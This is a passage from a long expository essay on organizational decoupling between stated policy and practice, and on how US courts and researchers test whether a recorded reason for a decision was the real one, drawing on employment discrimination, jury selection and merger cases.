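Brunsson thinks organized hypocrisy can occur without any individual hypocrites. If the sales department promises quick delivery and the factory puts quality first, the company will say one thing and do another, even though everyone may be sincere. Budgets produce the same effect, because the final figures are a compromise between people who meant what they said. But he also says organizations sometimes seek a gap between decision and action. In Runtown, the same politicians ranked the school first before the election and next to last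 after it, so a lack of coordination between departments cannot fully explain the gap.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner treats inconsistency between words and actions as a choice. In his work on sovereignty, rulers affirm the principle that states should not interfere in each other's affairs, but break it when their interests require. Lipson (2006), in *Dilemmas of Global Governance*, contrasts this view with Brunsson's, in which the parts of an organization can contradict each other without anyone intending it. Each view could be true of different cases. If nobody intended the contradiction, there may be no memo or witness to reveal it, so an investigator has to find it by comparing what separate units said and did.

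An unintended contradiction may help an organization, but this benefit explains why the contradiction exists only if somebody noticed the benefit and kept the contradiction going, or if organizations without such contradictions tended to fail.

### Telling it apart from failure and second thoughts

People can break a promise without hypocrisy if they tried and failed, or if they learned something and changed their minds. Lipson tries to avoid the question of sincerity by defining organized hypocrisy as a persistent inconsistency between an organization's words and behaviour that arises in response to conflicting pressures. This definition excludes a single lapse. It is harder to tell whether an inconsistency is a response to conflicting pressures, because almost every public body faces them, including those that are just bad at carrying out their plans.

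The town of Runtown took seven years to start expanding. A majority always favored expanding in some direction, but the direction it favored changed several times. A researcher who saw only the decisions and the empty fields might suspect hypocrisy, even though the councillors could have meant every vote. The school is more suspicious because it fell so far so soon after the election, and Brunsson mentions no new information that would explain it. Comparing towns with similar budgets and demands would provide better evidence. If promises compensate for actions, the towns that promised a school should have had less trouble building something else.

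Christensen and colleagues object that Brunsson concentrates on how talk relieves pressure in the present and plays down how it can lead to action later. They cite a study in which Shell's grand statements about sustainable development drew the company into discussions with its critics and eventually changed some of its practices. They accept that talk does not always lead to action. Several chocolate makers have declared their support for ending child slavery, but cheap cocoa production in West Africa still depends on child labour. In its first year, a gap between words and deeds looks much the same whether or not it will later close. Christensen and colleagues think it is more likely to close when outsiders take the words seriously and demand that the organization live up to them.

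According to Skelley, Brunsson's 1989 book accepts that unrealistic goals can change what employees regard as feasible. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears, since Brunsson did not think talk always works against action.

### Brunsson's defence of hypocrisy

Government Executive's *Organizational Hypocrisy* (2006), prompted by the American government's response to Hurricane Katrina, reports Brunsson's view that hypocrisy is not necessarily bad and may be the only way organizations can operate. If groups make demands that cannot all be met, a perfectly consistent organization would satisfy one group and lose the others' support. Hypocrisy gives each group something, so the organization can keep working.

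Brunsson adds that organizations that are good at reflecting conflicting demands last longer. He points out that states, churches and universities have survived for centuries, while industrial companies have very short average lives. This is weak evidence, because states can raise taxes and a company may disappear because another one buys it. Skelley similarly objects that the whole theory rests on a few case studies, which Brunsson presents with more confidence than they may justify.

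Even if hypocrisy helps an organization survive, its principals may want something else. Runtown could not have built everything its voters wanted, but its politicians could have told them before the election that the school was unlikely. Some voters might then have chosen different politicians.

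## How common is decoupling, and does it last?

Meyer and Rowan did not count decoupled organizations, and Brunsson drew mainly on a few Swedish municipalities. A researcher usually has to spend months inside an organization to find out whether it follows its own policies, which is hard to do for hundreds of organizations. The management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac avoided this problem by studying corporate policies that can be tracked through figures in public filings and financial databases.

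### Incentive plans that granted nothing

From the 1970s, many American companies adopted long-term incentive plans for their top executives. These plans promise shares or cash if the company meets profitability targets over three to six years, and investors liked them because they tie executives' pay to performance. But a plan has no effect until the company makes grants under it. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) compared adoption with use at 570 of the largest U.S. corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted a plan and then used it little or not at all. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) reports that 54 percent of the plans resulted in no grants of shares.

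Unused plans were most common at companies with powerful chief executives and at companies that had performed poorly. Westphal and Zajac argue that chief executives dislike the risk of performance-based pay, and that powerful ones can get the board to adopt a plan without applying it to them. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans, while later ones seem to have wanted the legitimacy that a plan by then brought, as Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts.

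Companies that did not implement a plan when they adopted it never did so, according to *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998). Investors gave them little reason to, since in data from more than 400 corporations over ten years, the stock market reacted favourably to new plans even when the company did not implement them. Adopting a plan without implementing it also made a company less likely to carry out other reforms that would have weakened the chief executive's control over the board. Brunsson's theory of compensation would predict this, since the plan relieved the pressure for changes that executives liked even less.

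### Buybacks that companies did not complete

In their 2001 study, Westphal and Zajac applied the same approach to share buybacks. In a buyback plan, the board typically authorizes the company to buy a certain number of its own shares. The purchases give shareholders cash that managers might otherwise spend on expansion or perks. The plan does not specify exactly when the company will buy. The study covered 412 large and medium-sized U.S. companies, which adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each year, they divided the number of shares a company bought by the number it could still have bought under its plan.

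The average was 9 percent a year. In plans from the preceding ten years, companies had left an average of 57 percent of the shares unbought.

Companies with powerful chief executives again did less of what they had announced. Westphal and Zajac's measure of power combined how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined the board after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies also bought fewer shares if they shared directors with companies that had neglected their own plans, and this effect was stronger where the chief executive was powerful. Westphal and Zajac infer that executives learn from their contacts that a company can announce a policy and leave it unused. Companies that had neglected an incentive plan also went on to buy fewer shares, so experience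 with one policy carried over to another.

The paper describes these political factors as strong predictors, but their effects in its main model are small. The yearly purchase rate averaged 9 percent, and it was about 0.4 percentage points lower when the chief executive's power was one standard deviation higher. Power therefore helps explain which companies bought less, but most of the variation must come from other factors.

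A company can also have a good reason for not buying back its shares. Westphal and Zajac mention an unexpected research project, a price war and a lawsuit, but argue that such events are random and so should not be related to the chief executive's power or the directors' contacts. This is a reasonable defence of their findings about what predicts decoupling, but a weaker one of the claim that decoupling is common, because a company that changed its plans after a lawsuit looks the same in the data as one that never meant to buy. A general shortage of money does not seem to explain the results, since companies with more cash flow per share bought slightly less.

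Other researchers view buybacks more favourably. *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (Phys.org, 2009) reports a study that found some companies announcing buybacks they never planned to pursue, to raise their share price. But the finance professor David Ikenberry said that such phantom programmes are rare and that most buybacks have sound economic motives. The two findings are compatible, since many companies may buy less than they announced even if few set out to mislead anyone. Counting every company that bought less than it announced would probably overstate decoupling, while counting only those that meant to mislead would probably understate it.

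Westphal and Zajac report that in separate work they found no sign that the market discounted buyback announcements, even as evidence built up that plans were going unfulfilled. They suggest this is because investors have to guess how other investors will react. If buyback announcements have always raised the share price, even an investor who doubts the company's intentions may do well to buy. In Meyer and Rowan's account, decoupling survives because people assume good faith, but here it could survive among sceptics, as long as each expects the others to buy.

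### How a gap closes

Some ceremonial policies eventually become real. *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), a longitudinal study by the sociologist András Tilcsik, followed one at a government agency in a post-Communist country. The agency had formally adopted a new budgeting system meant to make allocation more systematic, but its leaders went on allocating money largely as they had before. Tilcsik traced this to ideology. The agency's older leaders did not share the belief behind the system, that explicit, rational procedures produce better budgets.

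But the agency needed people who understood the new system to keep up appearances, and the people it hired tended to believe in the system. As these newcomers became more numerous and influential and the old leaders left, the agency began to budget the way its policy described.

Tilcsik studied only one agency, in a society that was changing quickly, so the new system might have taken hold anyway. Still, the mechanism could help explain why the unused incentive plans were never put into use. A budgeting system needs staff to run it, and they may one day be in charge, whereas an incentive plan can exist on paper without creating a job for anyone who wants to see it used. If this is right, the transport office's scoring sheets are more likely to start affecting decisions if the office hires a trained analyst to fill them in than if the director's secretary does it, because the analyst may become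 director.

A new leader can also close the gap by enforcing the official policy. Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school had long been officially committed to accountability, but its teachers were used to running their classrooms as they saw fit. Then a new principal began to enforce the policy and monitor the teachers. Hallett calls this recoupling, meaning that work is tied to a policy it had been separate from.

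As a result, teachers lost their sense of what others expected of them and what their work meant, which Hallett calls epistemic distress, and they organized against the principal. Meyer and Rowan had predicted that enforcing a ceremonial rule would cause conflict, as happened at this school. But the conflict does not show that the old arrangement was better for the pupils. It is also hard to tell from one school how much of the trouble came from the policy and how much from the way this principal enforced it. In the agency Tilcsik studied, people who believed in the policy gradually took over the work, whereas these teachers had to change their habits while they still thought their own methods were right.

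### Following the rule without serving its purpose

Closing the gap between policy and practice does not guarantee that the policy achieves anything. In their 2012 review, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argue that means–ends decoupling, in which an organization follows a rule that does not serve its purpose, has become more common than policy–practice decoupling. They attribute this to demands for accountability and transparency, which push organizations to do what their policies say in more and more areas, whether or not anyone knows that the policies work.

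Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024), in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, give the example of Nestlé's efforts against child labour on cocoa farms. The company set up a system to monitor its supply chain and deal with the cases it found, and it provided local training. An inspector could have concluded that Nestlé had done what it promised, but many years later the system had still not substantially reduced child labour.

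Bromley and Powell expect organizations in this position to become more complicated internally, to reform themselves continually, and often to divert resources from their main goals. All three result from trying to monitor activities whose effects are unclear. If a programme doesn't seem to work and nobody knows why, adding another measurement or revising the procedure is easier than abandoning a goal that everyone supports.

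The argument is plausible, but it comes from a review and critique of existing research. A direct test would count both kinds of gap in the same organizations before and after a new disclosure rule. There is evidence, though, that means–ends decoupling can last. Dick (2015) argues that part-time work in the British police is a sustained case because it did not serve its official purpose of retaining skills and experience.

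To find out why some companies avoid the problem, Athanasopoulou and colleagues compared four multinationals, using 81 interviews with managers and 70 reports, news articles and web pages. They identified social and environmental projects that the companies had clearly carried out, then checked whether managers and the intended beneficiaries thought the projects had worked. A mining company and a water company did well on this measure, while another mining company and a tobacco company did badly. All four described similar outside pressures, but the two successful companies investigated local conditions and adapted their projects to them, while the other two concentrated on standardizing their practices across the company.

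With only four companies, other differences between them could account for the result, and tobacco is an unusually hard industry in which to do good. But the finding is a problem for anyone who wants to reduce decoupling by inspection because, as Athanasopoulou and colleagues point out, outsiders find experimentation harder to evaluate. It is easy to check a company against its policy when it does the same thing at every mine, but a company that does something different at each one may look as though it has no policy at all.

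The same distinction applies to records of reasons. Suppose the city council finds out about the April scoring sheets and orders the transport office to record its reasons before it signs any contract. In its next file, the office writes that it chose Bexley because Bexley scored higher on the office's reliability index. This is true, since Bexley would have lost with a lower score. But nobody on the council knows what goes into the index or whether it predicts breakdowns, so the council cannot tell whether the choice was sensible or what to change if the machines fail. Meanwhile, the office has hired a records officer, redesigned the form twice, and stopped sending analysts to visit factories because they no longer have time.

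The recorded reason is faithful but nearly useless to the principal. It still improves on the April sheets, because the council now knows that the index decides purchases and can ask someone to test the index.

### When outsiders can already see the practice

Theories of decoupling usually assume that outsiders can read an organization's policies but cannot easily see its work. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, argues that many practices are now visible, and that organizations respond by reversing the usual pattern, doing the work but avoiding a written policy that commits them to it. Outsiders then expect less, and the organization can change or drop the practice later.

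Desai tested this using a nationwide panel of U.S. law enforcement agencies and their policies on community policing, in which officers work with residents on local problems. Agencies that used community policing practices more often were more likely to have formal policies on them. The relationship was weaker where agencies faced competing outside pressures and so needed more flexibility. Desai also expected powerful stakeholders could push agencies to adopt policies as the practices became more common, but found no support for this.

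The results fit Desai's explanation, but they do not show why an agency lacked a policy. A police chief might have wanted to keep the option to reassign officers. Or residents, the union and the mayor might have been unable to agree on what the policy should say, in which case the agency was not avoiding anything.

Desai's argument complicates Bromley and Powell's prediction about transparency. When the public can compare policy with practice, an organization can remove a discrepancy by changing the practice or by saying less. It might also say less about its reasons. The director of the transport office may be willing to tell people that the factory visit was decisive, but writing it in the file is riskier because the next losing bidder could demand a visit too. An organization with nothing to hide may therefore still omit a reason because it does not want to be bound by it.

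### Evidence about reasons

Nearly all of this research compares policies with conduct. It can show that a company announced a buyback and bought no shares, but not why the board approved the plan or why the company failed to carry it out. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations, and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordinating across the company, the gap between policy and conduct was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. Both kinds of gap would look the same in a data set of policies and outcomes.

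Zajac and Westphal came closer to testing recorded reasons in *Accounting for the Explanations of CEO Compensation*, which used 15 years of proxy statements, the documents companies send to shareholders before a vote. Companies gave two main explanations for their new incentive plans. Some used the language of agency theory, saying the plan would align executives' interests with shareholders', while others described the plan as a matter of managing human resources. Zajac and Westphal concluded that the explanations reflected both substance and symbolism.

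Westphal and Zajac report that plans described as serving shareholders' interests were financially no different from plans without that explanation. If concern for shareholders had led some companies to design their plans differently, we would expect their terms to differ. The lack of a difference suggests that investors could learn little about a plan from the stated reason. But it does not prove that the reason was false, because companies that gave no such explanation may have had the same concern and not mentioned it.

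A better test would need companies that differed in the reason itself, or a record of what directors said before they voted. Researchers can download data on share purchases for hundreds of companies, but they can rarely read records of a board's private discussions.

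## How do courts show that an employer's stated reason was not the real one?

Someone who sues an employer can often obtain the kind of private records that researchers lack. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's emails, phone records and personnel files and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. A judge also has to ask why one employer fired one person, whereas Westphal and Zajac studied whether hundreds of companies carried out their plans.

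Even with these powers, employees seldom find a message in which a manager admits an unlawful motive, so they usually rely on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which a jury could infer the motive. American courts have argued for more than fifty years about how that inference should work.

### The three steps

The usual method comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court case. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic. Green and other activists protested with a "stall-in" on the roads to the company's factories. Under the plan the Court described, drivers would block the roads, lock themselves in their cars and stay for an hour. When Green later applied for a mechanic's job, the company turned him down and gave the stall-in as its reason.

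The Court set out an order for the argument:

1. The employee makes a prima facie case, a basic showing that makes discrimination plausible. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied for a job he was qualified to do, that the company rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason for its decision. It has to offer some evidence for this reason but does not have to prove that it was the real one.
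3. The employee gets a chance to show that the stated reason is a pretext. Green, for example, might show that the company had kept or hired white workers who took part in similar protests.

To make a prima facie case, the employee has to rule out the most common innocent explanations, such as a lack of qualifications or a lack of vacancies. The employer then has to commit to a reason that the employee can test. Otherwise it could wait for the employee's evidence and choose whatever explanation fitted that evidence best.

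An employee who shows that the employer's stated reason was false must still prove discrimination, the Supreme Court held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993). Melvin Hicks, a Black correctional officer at a halfway house in Missouri, lost his job after a series of disciplinary actions. The trial judge found that the rule violations his employer cited were not the real reason, but thought that his supervisors might have pushed him out because they disliked him personally rather than because of his race. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that a jury that disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but does not have to.

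The four dissenting justices objected that this rewards employers who lie, because employees then have to disprove reasons that nobody has offered. That is a real drawback, since employers are made to state a reason so that employees know what to rebut. But the majority was right about the logic. A false reason suggests that someone is hiding something, but it takes other evidence to tell whether that is racism or a private feud. It is therefore easier to show that the recorded reason for a decision was not the real one than to show what the real one was.

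### The dismissal of Ahmed Ismael

Judge Tjoflat's opinion for the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Ismael v. Roundtree* (2025) describes an unusually well-documented dismissal. Ahmed Ismael, who was born in Iraq, became a deputy at the Richmond County Sheriff's Office in Georgia in 2020. He also worked off-duty security shifts at an adventure park with Lieutenant Everette Jenkins. The park's owner and general manager both said that Jenkins frequently made racist remarks to Ismael. Jenkins admitted calling Ismael a terrorist but denied the other remarks.

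Jenkins commanded the office's SWAT team, which Ismael hoped to join, so Ismael did not report him. In September 2021, Ismael failed the team's written exam. While driving home in uniform in his patrol car, he stopped at the Burke County sheriff's office to ask about jobs. The following Monday, September 20, he filed a complaint against Jenkins.

Sergeant William McCarty was responsible for investigating the complaint. Three days after Ismael filed it, someone at Burke County emailed McCarty to ask about Ismael. McCarty replied that Ismael wasn't very impressive, disclosed the complaint, and added that his disciplinary record was okay "thus far". On September 28, Ismael drove to Burke County again, this time for an interview. A captain then emailed Sheriff Richard Roundtree that the termination papers would be "ready by the time we finish talking with him", and Roundtree signed them the same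 day. The stated reason was the two trips in the patrol car.

Ismael sued, claiming that the office had fired him in retaliation for his complaint. The table lists his main evidence and, for each item, an innocent explanation that a jury might accept.

| Evidence | Why it suggests retaliation | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A colonel said an anonymous caller had told him about the first trip, but his phone records show no such call | The colonel may have invented the call to hide how the office found out | He may have misremembered the time, and Ismael really had made the trip |
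| McCarty began the termination report before anyone interviewed Ismael, contrary to the office's procedures | Nothing Ismael said could have changed the result | The officers may have thought the facts were already clear |
| Former employees said they often ran errands in patrol cars, that supervisors knew, and that nobody punished them | The office did not normally enforce the rule | Driving to a job interview may be worse than driving to the gym |
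| Roundtree and McCarty first insisted that Ismael was on duty, but McCarty later said he was probably off duty | They may have made up the reason afterwards | McCarty may have made an honest mistake about a shift |
| The office fired Ismael eight days after he complained | The complaint may have prompted the dismissal | The second trip took place on the day of the dismissal |

Ismael also pointed out that Roundtree and Jenkins had been very good friends for more than 25 years, and that the office had handled the two investigations differently. McCarty spent a month on the complaint against Jenkins and called at least seven officers. He never reached the park's owner or manager, although both had sent letters supporting Ismael. He concluded that he could not verify the allegations.

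The early termination report suggests that the interview was a formality, but the office could have decided in advance to fire Ismael for the reason it gave. The colleagues who went unpunished are better evidence on the counterfactual test, because they suggest that the office would not have fired a deputy for a personal errand if he had not also complained. Roundtree testified that the office had disciplined officers for similar violations, but he could not find a record or name a case.

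The evidence is stronger together because several innocent explanations would have to be true at once. But those explanations could share a cause, since a badly run office might skip its procedures, misremember phone calls and confuse its shifts without anyone intending to retaliate. General carelessness would not so easily explain why an office that had tolerated other officers' errands suddenly enforced the rule against Ismael.

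### When the stated reason is true

The trial judge granted summary judgment, which ends a case before it reaches a jury when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. In his view, evidence mattered only if it disproved the stated reason. He set aside the colleagues' errands because they were not similar enough to what Ismael had done.

The Eleventh Circuit reversed this decision because an employer's stated reason can be true, and can even have helped cause a firing, when an unlawful reason also helped cause it. Nobody disputes that Ismael drove to Burke County. Suppose the office would normally have given a deputy a warning for this, but fired Ismael because he had also accused the sheriff's friend. Then the trips and the complaint were both real reasons, since the absence of either one would have saved his job. Ismael would fail to show that the official reason was false, but he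 could still win at trial, because the law that applied to his claim requires only that the complaint made a difference.

The court told trial judges to ask instead whether all the circumstantial evidence forms a "convincing mosaic" from which a jury could infer an unlawful motive. Evidence of pretext can be part of this mosaic, but an employee does not need it. The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider, without finding that the sheriff's office had retaliated.

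In June 2025, Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that the pretext requirement "demands more than the text of Title VII", the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that covers employment (Bloomberg Law, *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test*, 2025). Under Title VII, an employee can win by showing that race or sex was one motivating factor, even if the employer had other motives. A lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw told Bloomberg Law that dropping the requirement would make cases less predictable.

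Considering all the evidence together does not help an employee who has very little of it. In the Fifth Circuit's *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026), Brandon Holloway said he was fired for complaining of racial discrimination, while the company said it fired him for misusing a company credit card and bypassing its purchasing department. Holloway relied mainly on the timing, and on having heard earlier that he would not lose his job over the credit card charges. But an internal audit had reported a second purchasing violation only weeks before he was fired, which would explain why the company became stricter. He had gathered no evidence about how the company treated other employees, and he admitted that his belief about their treatment was based on how he and others felt. He would probably have lost in the Eleventh Circuit too. Two of the three judges who ruled against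 him nevertheless wrote separately that the *McDonnell Douglas* framework is wrong.

### How alike must a comparator be?

Courts can compare the dismissed employee with a comparator, someone who is alike in every respect the recorded reason mentions but is of a different race or has not made a complaint. If the employer treated the comparator better, its stated reason probably was not enough to produce the decision. This comparison is the nearest substitute for rerunning the decision with one fact changed, which an investigator could do with an AI agent but a judge cannot do with a dismissal.

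Courts disagree about whether an employee needs a comparator and, if so, how similar the comparator must be. Joe Bravo, a Mexican American teacher in Dallas, lost his job after six students complained that he had made racially insensitive remarks. He claimed that the school district had fired him because of his ancestry, but he could not name a teacher of another background whom it had treated better. Judge Graves (2026), in *Bravo v. Dallas Independent School District*, held that his claim failed for this reason. In the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, an employee relying on circumstantial evidence has to show that the employer treated someone outside the employee's group better "under nearly identical circumstances".

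Bravo argued that the Supreme Court had overturned this rule in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said she had lost out to gay colleagues. The lower courts had required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and warned against inflexible versions of the prima facie case. Graves replied that *Ames* concerned a heavier burden on some groups, while the Fifth Circuit requires a comparator from everyone. He added that the circuit had already warned in earlier cases against being too rigid about who counts as similar.

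A strict rule keeps juries from guessing at motives when the evidence is thin. But some employees have no comparator because nobody else has been in their position. A school may never have had another teacher whom six students accused of insensitive remarks. The lack of a comparator is then no evidence of why the school fired the teacher, yet under the Fifth Circuit's rule it ends the case.

Whether two people are comparable also depends on how the employer describes its reason. If the sheriff's office fired Ismael for using a patrol car on a personal errand, a deputy who drove one to the gym is a good comparator, but if it fired him for visiting another employer in uniform, there may be no comparator. An employer can make almost any case unique by adding details, so it seems fair to hold it to the reason it gave at the time and to be suspicious of details it adds only after the employee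 has found a comparator. Some of these details will still be genuine, since managers don't write down everything they consider.

The strict rule may also encourage employers to keep more records. After the decision in Bravo's case, National Law Review's *Dare to Compare! 5th Circuit Reaffirms Comparator Requirement in Discrimination Cases* (2026) advised employers to keep documenting differences in their employees' conduct and disciplinary history. An employer that follows this advice may treat people more consistently, but it will also have more differences to cite when someone names a comparator, whether or not those differences affected its decision.

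The Supreme Court has so far not resolved the disagreement. In October 2026 it declined to hear the case of a Black career counselor who had asked it to revisit the framework (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*). In November it declined to hear Bravo (Law360, *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit*). It also declined to hear the case of a white former news anchor who said the Fifth Circuit's standard was too high (Law360, *Justices Won't Revisit Toss Of White Anchor's Race Bias Suit*).

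The Court usually gives no explanation when it refuses a case, so these refusals do not mean it approves of the Fifth Circuit's rule. The result can depend on where an employee works. In Georgia, Bravo could have asked the judge to consider his other evidence even though he had no comparator.

### Counting decisions

When an employer has made many similar decisions, courts can compare the pattern with what chance would produce. The Supreme Court adopted a method for doing this in two 1977 cases. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, Mexican Americans were about 79 percent of a Texas county's population but only 339 of the 870 people officials summoned for grand juries over eleven years. Random selection would have produced about 688. The Court measured the gap at about 29 standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a random result and the expected one, and the Court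 noted that a gap of more than two or three would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

Suppose that an employer hires 40 people from a large pool of qualified applicants, 30 percent of whom are women, and that only 4 of the 40 are women. If sex made no difference, then:

- The expected number of women is 40 × 0.3 = 12.
- The standard deviation is √(40 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 2.9.
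- The actual number is (12 − 4) / 2.9, or about 2.8 standard deviations too low.

An employer that ignored sex would hire four or fewer women among 40 people only about once in 400 tries. The number of hires matters as well as the proportion. If another employer hired one woman among ten people from the same pool, the proportion would be the same, but chance alone would produce one woman or none about 15 percent of the time.

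Among 4,000 employers that all ignored sex, about ten would by chance show a shortfall as large as the one in the example. An investigator who searches thousands of companies for the worst record should therefore require a bigger gap than an investigator who had a reason to suspect a particular company from the start.

The calculation also depends on the choice of pool, which was the main dispute in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. Over two years, this district in the suburbs of St. Louis hired 405 teachers, 15 of whom were Black. If the pool included teachers in the city, 15.4 percent of it was Black, so the expected number was 62 and the gap was more than six standard deviations. The district wanted to leave the city out because the city was making special efforts to recruit Black teachers. Without the city, the Black share of the pool was 5.7 percent, the expected number was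 23, and the gap was less than two standard deviations. The choice of pool therefore determined whether the hiring figures were overwhelming evidence or rather weak evidence. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide which pool was right.

Even with the right pool, a large gap makes it unlikely that the pattern arose by chance but does not rule out other explanations. In the example, the employer might have required experience in a trade that few women had entered. If we can exclude explanations like this, the figures are good evidence that the employer also had reasons for rejecting women that it did not state.

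A court can still learn little from the statistics about why the employer rejected any one woman. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants were women, and the employer rejected 296 of them, about 8 of whom would have got jobs if sex had made no difference. Without more information, the chance that a particular rejected woman was one of the eight is about 1 in 37. We could be nearly certain that the employer discriminated and still think that it would probably have rejected each of these women anyway. To judge an individual claim, a court would have to compare the woman's application with those of the men who got the jobs. According to Syfert's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a federal appeals court in 1981 read a footnote in the original opinion similarly, as suggesting that statistics may matter less in an individual's case than more particular evidence.

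### The jurors in Curtis Flowers's trials

In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court combined counts with a comparison of individuals. The case concerned jury selection, but the method is much the same as in employment law. In criminal trials, each side can remove a certain number of prospective jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Court ruled that prosecutors may not use these peremptory strikes to exclude people because of their race. If the defendant makes a prima facie case of discrimination, the prosecutor has to give reasons other than race for the strikes, and the judge decides whether they were the actual ones.

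The prosecutor Doug Evans tried Curtis Flowers, who is Black, six times for the murder of four people at a furniture store in Winona, Mississippi. Over the six trials, the State struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors it could have struck. At the sixth trial, 6 of the 26 prospective jurors were Black, and the State used five of its six strikes against them. If the State had chosen its six strikes at random, the chance of striking five or more Black jurors would have been about 1 in 1,900.

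But chance and race are not the only possible explanations. Winona has only about 5,000 people, and its Black residents may have been more likely to know Flowers's family, which would be a lawful reason to strike them. The Court therefore compared individual prospective jurors. The State said it had struck Carolyn Wright, a Black woman, partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father. Three of the white prospective jurors also knew many people involved in the case, but the State never questioned them individually about the witnesses they knew. The State also said, incorrectly, that Wright had worked with one of Flowers's sisters.

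The Court also counted questions. The State asked the five Black jurors it struck a total of 145 questions, an average of 29 each. It asked the eleven white jurors who served a total of 12, about one each.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of race, because a lawyer who is considering striking someone has reason to ask that person more questions. Craft (2019), in *For Curtis Flowers, a question of race*, counted the questions Evans asked all the prospective jurors in the sixth trial and found that he asked Black people 3.5 times as many on average as white people. The only Black juror he accepted got nine questions, nearly double the white average. The difference is smaller than in the Court's figures but still large.

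The State replied that Black jurors' answers had needed following up. Transcripts in Craft's article provide some evidence against this. Larry Blaylock, who is white, said that he knew several witnesses and that Evans's office had prosecuted a relative of his for murder. Evans asked him three questions, none about the witnesses. Pamela Chesteen, who is also white, served most of the Flowers family at her bank, and Evans accepted her assurance that this would not affect her. Evans repeatedly asked Tashia Cunningham, a Black woman, whether she worked side by side with Flowers's sister. When Cunningham denied it, he called a witness to contradict her, and the State said Cunningham was lying.

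Unequal questioning can also create the reasons a prosecutor later gives. A prospective juror who answers 29 questions is more likely to say something that could justify a strike than one who answers a single question. The two will then look different in the written record, even if the second would have given the same answers to the same questions.

The Court reversed Flowers's conviction by seven votes to two. It relied on all of this evidence together and did not decide whether any part of it would have been enough. It held that discriminatory intent had motivated the strike against Wright "in substantial part", which is a more limited finding than but-for causation.

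In dissent, Justice Thomas argued that the jurors' answers explained the additional questions, and that none of the white jurors the State accepted was really like Wright. The furniture store where the murders took place had once sued her over a debt, and if that mattered to Evans, no accepted white juror was an exact match for her. The majority held that a defendant does not have to find an identical white juror, a looser standard than the one the Fifth Circuit applied to Bravo. Flowers also had evidence that a dismissed employee can rarely get, because the same prosecutor had made the same kind of decision dozens of times in the same case.

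## Do fairness opinions and board minutes inform a merger decision or protect it?

Employment cases depend on why an employer made a decision, but when shareholders challenge a merger, courts often focus more on how carefully the directors made theirs. Directors therefore have a reason to collect evidence of care, usually minutes and a banker's letter stating that the price is fair. Delaware's courts set most of the rules because more than half of American public companies are incorporated there.

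### The sale of Trans Union

Trans Union leased railcars and had more tax credits than it could use. In 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, considered selling it to a company with more taxable income. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) describes how he arrived at a price. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, had roughly calculated whether the company's managers could buy it with borrowed money. At $50 a share, its cash flow would easily cover the debt, but at $60 covering it would be very difficult. The shares were trading at about $38 when Van Gorkom settled on $55 and took that figure to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially.

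Pritzker wanted an answer by Sunday evening, September 21. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday without telling most of the directors what it was about. He spoke for 20 minutes but did not say that he had proposed the price himself or how he had chosen it. The directors had no documents supporting the price. Romans told them that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range, and nobody asked him why. They approved the merger after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera. Neither he nor any other director had read it.

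Shareholders sued, and the directors relied on the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Shareholders who claim that directors were uninformed must show gross negligence. The Delaware Supreme Court held that these directors were grossly negligent because they did not know where the price came from or what the company was worth. They had compared the offer with the market price, even though they knew the market had consistently undervalued the shares.

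Nobody had accused the directors of fraud or bad faith, and the court treated their motives as irrelevant, so the case was not about pretext. The directors probably did approve the sale because $55 was far above the market price, but they failed to check whether that was a good reason.

The directors also argued that they had accepted the offer on condition that Trans Union could take a better one. They added that none arrived over the next four months. The court refused to judge the September decision by what the directors learned later. It also pointed out that no such condition appeared in the minutes, the meeting notes or the board's resolution. The condition was missing from the signed agreement too, which makes it less likely that the board had simply forgotten to record it.

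### How bankers' letters became routine

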